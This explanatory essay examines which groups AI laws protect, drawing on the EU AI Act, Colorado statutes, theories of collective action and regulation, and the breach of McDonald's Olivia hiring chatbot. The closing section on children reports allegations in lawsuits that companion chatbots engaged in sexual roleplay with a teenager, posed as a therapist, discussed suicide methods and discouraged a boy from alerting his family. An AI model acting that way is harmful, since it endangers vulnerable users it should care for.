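# Which Affected Groups AI Regulation Protects, and Why

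## Who is affected by AI, and what counts as being protected by law

AI safety regulation, in the broad sense, is the set of rules meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It includes laws on the most advanced models, as well as rules on chatbots for children, software that screens job applicants, and what companies tell shareholders about their AI. These rules protect different groups, and it is often hard to tell which from a law's title.

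A single hiring chatbot can affect five groups of people. According to the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry (*Would you like an IDOR with that?*, ian.sh), 90% of McDonald's franchisees use Olivia, a chatbot made by the American company Paradox.ai, to handle recruitment. Olivia collects applicants' contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test, where they mark phrases such as "enjoys overtime" as "Me" or "Not Me". In mid-2025 the two researchers logged in to a staff page with "123456" as both username and password. Another flaw then let them view other applicants' records by changing a number, and these numbers went up to about 64 million. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged the case in its database of AI incidents as *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025). Paradox.ai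 fixed the flaws in little more than a day. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the company said publicly that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing candidate information and that no data had leaked online.

### The five groups

The restaurant manager who logs in to read Olivia's conversations is a user, a person who chooses to use an AI product. Paradox.ai is the developer, which makes the system, and the restaurant is the deployer, which uses it on others. The applicant also types into the chat, but has to if they want the job.

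That applicant is better described as a decision subject, a person about whom an AI system makes or shapes a decision. Tenants and benefits claimants can be decision subjects too. The definition includes "shapes" to cover cases like this one, where Olivia did the preparatory work but a person may have made the final decision. When Carroll and Curry submitted their own application, it stopped after the personality test, apparently to wait for a human reviewer.

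Investors are affected less directly. In October 2025 the listed software company Workday (2025) announced that it had completed its purchase of Paradox.ai, so anyone who holds Workday shares now has a stake in Olivia. If the company overstated what its AI could do and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders would lose money even if they had never used Olivia.

Data workers are further away still. They are paid to label, write, rate or filter the material that developers use to train and run AI systems. Software that reads free text usually depends on such work, for instance by people who sort thousands of sample answers by meaning. Neither Carroll and Curry nor Krebs on Security mentions anyone who did this for Olivia, and such omissions are fairly typical when products like it come to public notice.

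The last group is third parties, people whom an AI system harms even though they do not use it, invest in it or work on it, and are not assessed by it. For example, if an applicant had typed a former boss's name and phone number into the chat as a reference, the exposed record would have included the boss's details, even though the boss had not applied for anything.

These are roles, and one person can hold several. A student might ask a chatbot for help with an essay, apply for a job through Olivia, label images for extra money and own a small stake in Workday through a savings plan. The role also depends on the harm. An unfair rejection harms an applicant as a decision subject, while a leak harms the same applicant much as it harms the former boss. An affected group is a set of people whom AI can harm in the same way, whether or not they know it or act together. Most rejected applicants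 do neither, so their interest is diffuse, unlike that of a group represented by a union or trade body.

Other classifications divide these groups differently. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology directory of AI actors, the entry *Affected Stakeholder* covers both communities subject to automated decisions and advocacy groups. The directory has separate entries for users, deployers and two kinds of developer, but none for data workers or investors.

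### The names that laws give people

A law identifies the people it covers through the terms it defines. The EU AI Act, the general AI law that the European Union adopted in 2024, mostly names businesses. Article 3 defines the provider (the Act's word for the developer), the deployer, the importer, the distributor and the authorised representative, who acts in the Union on a provider's behalf. Together with product manufacturers, these are the Act's "operators". Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, found that providers appear in more than 80 of the Act's 113 articles.

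The Act refers to people affected by an AI system's use as "affected persons" without defining the term. It defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system "under its authority". Fabiano takes authority to mean the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system, which a bank has and its loan applicants do not. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home is not a deployer. Private users therefore don't have a deployer's duties, but no other defined role fits them either. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which compares the Act with research on explainable AI (methods for making a system's outputs understandable), attributes this gap to the Act's focus on roles relevant to product safety.

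Of the five groups, decision subjects come off best from this vocabulary. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the official text of the right to explanation, a person can ask the deployer what part an AI system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right has several conditions:

- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, which here means one in a listed sensitive use such as recruitment. (High-risk systems carry the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban.)
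- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act deals with third parties mainly when they are harmed. If a system leads to a death, or to serious harm to health, property or the environment, the provider must report it as a "serious incident", whoever the victim is. According to Fabiano, the report is due within 15 days at the latest. The provider owes this duty to the authorities rather than to the injured bystander.

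The EU AI Act defines "training data" but not the data workers who label it. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, mentions workers only as people on whom employers use AI. It also covers affected persons "located in the Union", so a labeller in Nairobi could not qualify even if "affected persons" were read broadly. The Act does not name investors, who rely on securities law instead.

In the United States, state legislators often put protections of this kind into consumer law, so who is protected depends on how the law defines "consumer". Colorado has defined the word in two opposite ways. Its Privacy Act, in effect since July 2023, protects residents acting in "an individual or household context", and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)* explains that this excludes employees and job applicants. A Denver resident is therefore a consumer when joining a restaurant's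 rewards programme but not when applying for a job there, and as an applicant has no right under that Act to see, correct or delete what the hiring software collected.

In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly took the opposite approach in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers automated systems used in consequential decisions, meaning decisions about access to important things such as work, housing, credit, insurance, schooling or health care. The law uses the first half of the Privacy Act's definition of "consumer", omits the half that contains the exclusion, and adds employees and job applicants by name. However, it covers work only where the job creates or may create "an employer-employee relationship". If a platform's algorithm stops sending tasks to a freelance data labeller, the law probably does not cover that decision.

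A person who fits none of the groups a law names has no claim under that law, however real the harm. They have to find an older law that covers them under a different name. In Europe, the former boss whose number leaked could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It protects every "data subject", meaning anyone the data identifies or could identify, and the AI Act leaves that protection in place. The freelance labeller in Colorado would find it harder to identify such a law.

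### Five questions to ask of every law

The answers to five questions determine whether a law protects a group or only mentions it.

1. Does the law cover the group? The definitions settle this, as with Colorado's job applicants.
2. Does it put a duty on someone? Singapore's governance framework for AI describes good practice in detail, but companies follow it voluntarily.
3. Is it in force? The duties in Senate Bill 26-189 begin on 1 January 2027. In December 2026 a rejected applicant in Colorado cannot yet invoke them.
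4. Does anyone enforce it? Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025. Officials can request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but the Act has no fines for private companies.
5. Can the injured person get a remedy? A remedy may be money, a fresh decision or an order to stop. The strongest route to one is usually a private right of action, which lets the injured person, and not only a public official, sue under the law. Neither of the two Colorado laws has one.

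The Singaporean and Japanese examples come from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. It records legal force separately from detail, because a long recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. It also does not infer enforcement or outcomes from a policy's text, which seems right. A reader can answer the first three questions from the statutes, but the fourth requires a record of investigations and penalties, and the fifth requires cases in which somebody obtained something.

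A "no" to any of the first three questions leaves a person with nothing to enforce, because the law does not cover them, imposes no duties, or has not taken effect. A "yes" to one of the last two can partly make up for a "no" to the other. An active regulator may protect people who cannot sue, and a private right of action may protect people whom the regulator ignores.

A law can cover a group and still fail to protect it at every later step. Suppose a state passes an Applicant Fairness Act, whose opening section covers "every person whom an automated system screens for work". The Act requires each employer to keep a written policy on fair screening, but not to follow it or show it to anyone. It takes effect only once the state's labour department issues rules, which have no deadline and arrive four years later. Even then, only the department may enforce the Act. The department must first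 give an employer 90 days to fix a violation, and the legislature has given it no money for inspectors. Any fine goes to the state treasury, and applicants cannot sue.

This Act gives no remedy to an applicant whom a chatbot wrongly rejects, even though applicants are its subject and appear in its title. Adding a right to sue would not be enough to fix this. The Act only requires employers to have a document, so applicants could sue over a missing document but not over an unfair rejection. To protect them from unfair rejection, the law would also need a duty that covers it.

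### The claim under test

The claim is that the AI rules of 2024 to 2026 protect users and investors, and neglect data workers, decision subjects and third parties.

A consistent gap across the five questions would be evidence for it. Rules for users and investors would be in force, regulators would be bringing cases, and injured people would be recovering money, but rules for the other groups would have gone no further than a definition, a postponed start date or a complaint form. The evidence would be much stronger if legislators weakened or delayed protection for a neglected group while leaving users' protection unchanged.

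A new law that gives decision subjects, data workers or third parties a working remedy would count against the claim, as would a law for users that nobody enforces. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports one possible example, a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 that bars employers from pleading their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law helps only decision subjects. The history of the EU AI Act is also partial evidence against the claim. The digital rights network EDRi (2022) complained that the draft gave people affected by AI no individual rights and no redress, but the final text includes a right to explanation and a right to complain.

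Older law makes the test harder to apply. Investors could sue over false statements long before anyone sold AI, so a shareholder's victory may reveal little about the new rules. Similarly, a group that an AI law leaves out has not necessarily been neglected, because another law may already protect it. EU lawmakers wrote in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's official preamble, that Union and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm. They added only that anyone may complain to the authority that supervises the market.

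Critics doubt that this is enough. Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* points out that the authority need not answer or investigate such a complaint. Hermes Center (2026) contrasts this right to complain with the detailed complaint system under the GDPR. On compensation, *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) argues that the AI Act guarantees none, that product liability law covers material harm such as death or damaged property, and that the GDPR provides compensation only where the harm arises from personal data. It seems doubtful, then, that an applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software has an "effective" remedy. Such a claim does not fit easily under product liability law, and a GDPR claim would require a data protection breach. The applicant could still rely on discrimination law, but only by showing that they lost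 the job because of their age, sex or race.

American courts are now deciding how far older laws apply to AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday over screening tools other than Olivia, partly under a 1967 federal age discrimination statute. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and in November 2026 it asked the judge to break up the group. If it succeeds, the applicants would have to pursue their claims individually, Mills notes. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

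## Why some groups win protection: the main theories and their rivals

If the judge breaks up the group in *Mobley v. Workday*, each applicant will have to decide whether one claim is worth the cost of pursuing it. The American economist Mancur Olson explained much of politics through decisions like this. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people in large groups usually don't act together to advance a common interest, even when every member wants the same result and would gain from it. Social scientists had often assumed that they would.

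### Group size and the cost of acting

Olson's argument concerns collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to obtain them. A law that makes a product safer is a collective good because it protects customers who never wrote to their representative as well as those who did. Call the total gain to the group V, the fraction of it that goes to one member F, and the cost of obtaining the good C. That member gains F × V, so acting alone makes sense only if F × V is larger than C. F usually shrinks as a group grows, so even a large total gain may give no single member a reason to act.

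In an invented example, a legislature is considering a rule that would stop AI shopping assistants from steering customers towards overpriced goods. The rule would cost 20 firms $2 million each, or $40 million, and save a million customers $60 each, or $60 million. The gains exceed the costs by $20 million, so the rule is worth having. A lobbying campaign costs $500,000, and if only one side runs one, that side wins.

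Any one of the 20 firms could pay for the whole campaign and still be $1.5 million better off. No customer would spend $500,000 to save $60. In Olson's terms, each firm has 1/20 of its side's stake, well above the 1/80 ($500,000 divided by $40 million) at which paying for the campaign alone breaks even. Each customer has a millionth of the customers' stake and would need more than 1/120, so a customer would pay alone only if fewer than 120 people shared the $60 million equally.

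The customers could split the bill at 50 cents each. But a customer who doesn't pay still saves $60 if the campaign succeeds, and one person's 50 cents will not decide whether it does. Someone would also have to find a million customers and ask them for money, which could easily cost more than it raised. So the rule loses. In a similar case from OpenStax's textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics*, ten companies lobby against a clean air rule that would cost them $8 million each but would be worth about $3.4 billion to the public.

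Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone. The 20 firms are a privileged group because each of them gains that much. In an "intermediate" group no member gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice who is not contributing, and they may or may not organise. The million customers are a "latent" group, where nobody notices whether any one person helps.

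Latent groups can still organise if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise people who don't. Some unions made membership a condition of employment. Professional associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. A group may also have an organisation that it set up for another purpose, so it has already done the work of organising.

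People at the bottom of the labour market rarely have any of this. Olson noted in an economics dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), that the unemployed cannot make membership a condition of jobs they don't have, and do not gather at a workplace where they could form a picket line. The same is true of people rejected by hiring software. His 1965 book ends with the "forgotten groups" that have no lobby at all, starting with migrant farm labourers. Data workers who label images at home for an online platform seem to be in a similar position.

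Olson's theory predicts that large funds will win protection but people with a few shares in a savings plan will not, unless something such as securities law organises them. He used the small shareholders of large companies as an example of a group that fails to act, because each owns too little to make removing bad managers worth the effort.

Olson also made an exception for voting, which takes so little effort that many people do it without weighing what they will gain. A large group without a lobby can therefore still matter in elections if its members know about an issue and care enough to vote on it.

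### What industry wants from regulation

Olson's theory mostly explains which groups lobby, while the Chicago economist George Stigler was more interested in what they ask for. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Politicians provide these because their parties need votes and money, and most voters have little reason to study the details.

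Stigler's example was a quota on imported oil, which he said cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Most of them would have rejected it in an informed vote. But a politician could not build a career on the support of everyone who mildly disliked oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary naval shipyards. Each industry, meanwhile, would work to replace a politician who refused its demands.

Some of Stigler's evidence came from American trucking. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. He found that the limits were stricter where railway journeys were shorter, and looser where farmers had more trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks,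 though this fits the ordinary explanation that legislators were protecting the roads.

A second test was less successful. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and its members lived in big cities. Across 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant. All nine were in the expected direction, but he conceded that the results were "not robust".

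Later economists have mostly kept Stigler's idea but no longer claim that it holds "as a rule". ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) says that his conclusion is true in some cases but not all, and another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a rule may improve safety and still favour large firms. For example, American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small ones. Evidence that big AI companies support a law or benefit from it therefore does not show that the law protects nobody else.

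The theory can also explain why there is no rule at all. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, criticised economists for seeing the influence of special interests in what governments do but not in what they don't do. One of his examples was the cotton and textile industry, which had helped weaken standards for flammable fabrics. This half of the theory is probably the more relevant one for the groups that AI laws leave out.

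This kind of influence is now usually called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), write that most commentators on AI use the term only for Stigler's model, in which established companies back strict rules to keep out new competitors. Their own broader definition covers any policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, which can include a rule that companies have weakened. Lobbying alone does not count as capture, because companies sometimes provide information that regulators need.

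In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews as a way industry shapes policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep out small competitors. One feared that legislators would drop duties for developers of general-purpose models and keep them only for deployers.

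These are impressions from a small sample, and the interviews predate most of the laws discussed here. The interviews are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of whether they succeed.

Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that timing also matters, because lawmakers often learn what harm a technology does only after people have started using it widely. Meanwhile the industry grows and gains political power, so by the time lawmakers know what to do, they may no longer be able to act. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections, as a warning. He suggests that legislatures give an agency clear authority over AI early, or keep the richest parts of the industry separate from those that employ the most people.

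Callander argues, but does not test, that an interest group's power once it has organised depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and where its votes are. The same factors apply to the groups that AI harms. Parents vote in every constituency, whereas a labeller in Nairobi has no vote in Brussels or Washington, however sympathetic the public may be.

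### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that one theory could explain all regulation. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), reports that he thought such a theory would be about as useful as a single explanation of disease. Wilson instead asked whether a rule's costs fall on a few people or many, and whether its benefits go to a few or many. The combinations give four kinds of politics.

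| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: the organised side opposes the rule, and someone has to take up the public's case |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the few who gain usually get their way | Majoritarian politics: neither side has a special reason to organise, so general opinion matters more |

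The invented rule on shopping assistants is an example of entrepreneurial politics. By Olson's reasoning it should fail, yet the United States passed many such rules in the 1960s and 1970s, including rules on pollution and car safety. Wilson attributed them to "policy entrepreneurs", such as campaigners or senators, who can rouse a public that would not have organised itself.

The best-known example is Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous cars, in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 the company's president had to apologise to him at a Senate hearing. By September the country had a federal car safety law, even though drivers were no better organised than before.

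It is hard to predict when such a person will appear, but after a spread-out group wins, someone can nearly always be given the credit. The theory is therefore easier to apply to the past than to the future. DeLong reports another objection, from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that people often don't know how a rule's costs and benefits will be distributed. This objection is serious in the case of hiring software, since nobody knows how many good applicants it rejects.

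Wilson's categories also apply to rules rather than to groups. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that they depend on whether a given change spreads or concentrates costs and benefits. A law that makes developers of hiring software test their products places most of the cost on a few companies. If the law also makes every employer explain every rejection, it spreads the cost over thousands of businesses, many of which already belong to trade associations. Applicants gain from either version of the law but face different opponents.

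### Power and public image

None of this takes account of whether people like the group in question. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argued that politicians consider a group's power together with its public image, because they care how other voters will react to a policy as well as how the group itself will. They distinguished four types:

- Advantaged groups, such as business and veterans, are powerful and have a good image. They get more benefits than their case justifies and fewer burdens.
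- Contenders, such as the rich and big unions, are powerful but unpopular. Their benefits tend to be hidden and their burdens visible but largely symbolic.
- Dependents, such as children and disabled people, are popular but weak. They get too few benefits and too many burdens.
- Deviants, such as criminals and drug addicts, are weak and unpopular. They get hardly any benefits and a great deal of punishment.

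Children's good image wins them attention, but because they lack power, the theory predicts that they will still get less than they need and that some of the rules may restrict children rather than companies.

The theory also suggests that punishing deviants is one of the easiest things for a politician to do, provided it serves some public purpose. Victims of sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people made with AI) have little political power as a group, but the people who make the images also have little power, and they have a very bad reputation. The theory would therefore predict a strict ban, even though it also predicts too little help for groups like the victims.

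A group's image can change, and politicians try to change it. Schneider and Ingram mention people with AIDS, whom some Americans regarded as little better than criminals until children and the basketball player Magic Johnson became known as victims. A benefits claimant whom software flags for fraud could be seen as the victim of a faulty system or as a suspected cheat. Some groups have no clear image. Schneider and Ingram's example was ordinary motorists, and data workers may be another.

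They acknowledged that their table of groups was hypothetical, because nobody had studied how elected officials saw these groups. *Social Construction and Policy Design*, by Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, found 111 empirical applications of the theory between 1993 and 2013. Yet Kreitzer and Smith wrote in *Reproducible and Replicable* (2018) that nobody had systematically tested whether people agree on which groups belong to which type. *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* (2020) finds examples of all four types among young people, so even children are not always "dependents".

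Robert Lieberman raised a more basic objection in *Social Construction (Continued)* (1995), an exchange with Ingram and Schneider. He called the theory circular, since a group's image shapes policy and policy shapes its image. Ingram and Schneider replied that they wanted to understand this influence in both directions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because researchers may infer that a group had a good image from the fact that it won a new law. To avoid this, they have to judge the image from evidence that predates the law.

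### Disasters and named victims

Public attention can change much faster than a group's size, wealth or reputation. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The standard American example is the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster of 1937.

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug, and the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. The company did not test the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it to. Of 353 patients who took it that autumn, 105 died, including 34 children. The Food and Drug Administration could not seize a drug for being dangerous. It could act only because the word "elixir" in the product's name falsely implied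 that it contained alcohol.

Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and finally passed one in June 1938. It newly required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, which is the older half of the rule that Peltzman says favours large firms. Patients were as scattered in 1938 as they had been in 1933, so Olson's theory alone cannot explain the change. The disaster probably explains it, although it helped that a bill was ready. But the deaths were also strong evidence that the old law was inadequate, so legislators who cared only about public safety would have had good reason to replace it.

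Stories like this one are a biased sample, because people seldom write about disasters that changed nothing. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the US Senate. The proposal had named victims and enormous publicity behind it, but it also faced a well-organised opposition.

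Some psychologists think that naming a victim in itself makes people more willing to help. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid people $5 to complete surveys and then invited them to give part of it to a charity for hungry children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of the story.

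This "identifiable victim effect" now looks doubtful, or at least small. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the 2007 research with about 1,000 people and found no effect. None of these studies involved legislators. A named teenager with a record of chatbot conversations could still plausibly get more attention than a statistic about rejected job applicants, but the experiments are weak evidence for this.

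### When weak groups win

In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull of Harvard Business School rejects the premise of this debate. He argues that weak, spread-out interests often win, using cases from consumer credit, medicines, retail and farming in Europe and the United States. In his view, a group's main difficulty is persuading others that its demand is legitimate, and organisation matters less. An industry that asks for a favour looks selfish. Campaigners can do better by forming what he calls a legitimacy coalition, in which activists, officials and some companies agree on a story about the public interest.

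In the shopping assistant example, suppose that three of the 20 firms already give honest recommendations. The rule would cost them nothing and would hurt their competitors, so one of the three might pay for the customers' campaign. Olson's arithmetic allows for this, because a group can act if just one member has enough to gain. Trumbull adds that such alliances are common, whereas Wilson thought the public needed an unusual person or a scandal to defeat an organised industry.

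Trumbull's cases show that weak groups can win, but not how often they do. Someone who studies political battles will only find groups that managed to start one, so the sample would leave out Olson's forgotten groups.

Public opinion ought to help weak groups if politicians follow it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with features varied at random, and chose one from each pair. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gap between government regulation and self-regulation by companies. People who expected AI to affect them personally preferred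 safety more strongly.

The researchers conclude that governments, especially the American one, are out of step with the public. This fits Olson's theory, since millions of people can share a preference without being organised. But the survey asked people to choose between proposals, which does not show whether they would change their vote over AI. It also asked about safety in general rather than which groups to protect. On AI in the workplace, participants had no clear preference between rules made by governments and rules made by companies, which is discouraging for job applicants.

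Simpler explanations give lobbying and sympathy little weight. Legislators may start with the most severe harms, and a child's death is worse than a rejected job application. They may also act where there is better evidence of harm. A chatbot leaves a written record of the conversation, but an applicant usually can't tell whether software made the decision, let alone whether it was unfair. Cost matters too, since a ban on apps that make fake nude images threatens very little useful business, while rules on automated decisions affect banks, landlords and employers. Some laws are also easier to write, since defining a fake sexual image of a real person takes less work than defining unfair treatment by an algorithm.

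These explanations deserve serious consideration, partly because they do not assume that anyone behaved badly, but they partly overlap with the political ones. Unions and shareholders' lawyers collect evidence for the people they represent, and the companies that would pay for a rule supply much of the information about its cost. A group without an organisation may seem to have a weak case because nobody has gathered the evidence for it. Barriers to suing make this worse, since lawsuits are one way evidence becomes public.

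One way to separate the two kinds of explanation is to compare groups that suffer similar harm but differ in how well organised they are. Another is to look at timing. If legislators weaken a law after companies lobby against it, and nobody has learned anything new about the harm or the cost of preventing it, then severity and evidence cannot be the reason for the change.

### What each theory predicts

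Most of these theories are not about AI, so the table's predictions are inferences from them. "Strong" means a rule that is in force and enforced, or one that gives injured people a remedy. "Bystanders" are third parties whom a disaster involving advanced AI might harm.

Almost every theory predicts weak protection for data workers and decision subjects. If their protection does prove weak, that will support the claim that the new rules neglect them, but it will do little to explain why. A lasting, well-enforced law protecting either group would be more informative, and would support Trumbull's theory.

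Bystanders are a better test because the possible harm to them is the most severe, but no disaster has focused attention on it and the evidence is mostly about risks. Strong protection for them now would suggest that lawmakers respond to severity, or that a policy entrepreneur or a broad coalition has succeeded without a disaster. Children and investors also help tell the theories apart. Children have no power of their own but attract public sympathy, which large investors are powerful enough to do largely without.

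| Theory | Children | Investors | Decision subjects | Deepfake victims | Data workers | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson: organisation | Weak, unless existing parents' groups take up the issue | Strong for large funds, weak for small shareholders | Weak | Weak | Weak, especially if they work from home | Weak |
| Stigler: industry demand | Weak, or on terms that suit large firms | Strong where large funds want it | Weak | Possible, as large firms lose little | Weak | Weak, or rules that keep out competitors |
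| Wilson: costs and benefits | Strong only with an entrepreneur | Depends on which organised side is stronger | Strong only with an entrepreneur | Strong with an entrepreneur, as opponents are weak | Weak, as employers are better organised | Strong only with an entrepreneur |
| Schneider and Ingram: power and image | Some, but less than they need | Strong | Weak for benefits claimants, unclear for applicants | Strong, through punishment of offenders | Weak | Unclear, as they have no fixed image |
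| Focusing events and named victims | Strong | Weak, except after a crash | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak until a disaster |
| Trumbull: legitimacy | Strong | Strong for small savers | Strong if some companies join in | Strong | Possible with allies | Strong if some companies join in |
| Severity of harm | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Evidence, cost and ease of drafting | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak, as work crosses borders | Weak |
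| **Do the theories disagree?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Mainly Trumbull against the rest** | **Mainly Olson against the rest** | **Little** | **Yes** |

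## Children who use chatbots

The theories differ most clearly on children, who attract public sympathy but cannot vote or pay lobbyists. A group of American chatbot laws is a good test of these theories, because legislators passed the first one soon after a mother sued over her teenage son's death.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which holds a licence to the technology. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that one chatbot had posed as her son's romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. She said it engaged in sexual roleplay with him and never suggested human help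 when he confided suicidal thoughts.

Records of children's conversations with chatbots are useful evidence, but the companies hold them. Garcia's lawyers had read her son's last messages, but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", but she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive it.

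The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. The court dismissed the case and gave the companies and Garcia 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, and the case appears to be over. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies were also settling with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms. These families have probably received money, but they did not win a ruling that anyone else can use.

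Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), filed on 26 August, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. According to the complaint, the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice, and offered to draft a note. His parents blame design choices such as flattering users and remembering personal details. They are seeking damages and a court order requiring safeguards. They are suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed investors who, they say, pressed for an early release.

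OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The Raines' case is still pending. In February 2026, a judge's order (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) grouped it with 11 other suits and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several of the families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a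 15-year-old.

### How quickly the laws came

New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025, a little over 14 months after Sewell Setzer's death and less than seven months after his mother sued. The law requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

California's better-known law, Senate Bill 243, followed on 13 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued and six months after their son Adam died. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* dates the proposal to 30 January 2025, when Adam was still alive, so the Garcia suit, then three months old, is a much more plausible trigger than his death. The Raine case may have helped the bill through its last weeks, much as the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths helped a drug bill that Congress had been considering for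 years.

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate on 16 September 2025. The other witnesses were an anonymous mother and representatives of the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video game characters that cannot discuss sensitive subjects, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT probably qualifies as a companion chatbot, since people use it for much more than work, but OpenAI could dispute this.

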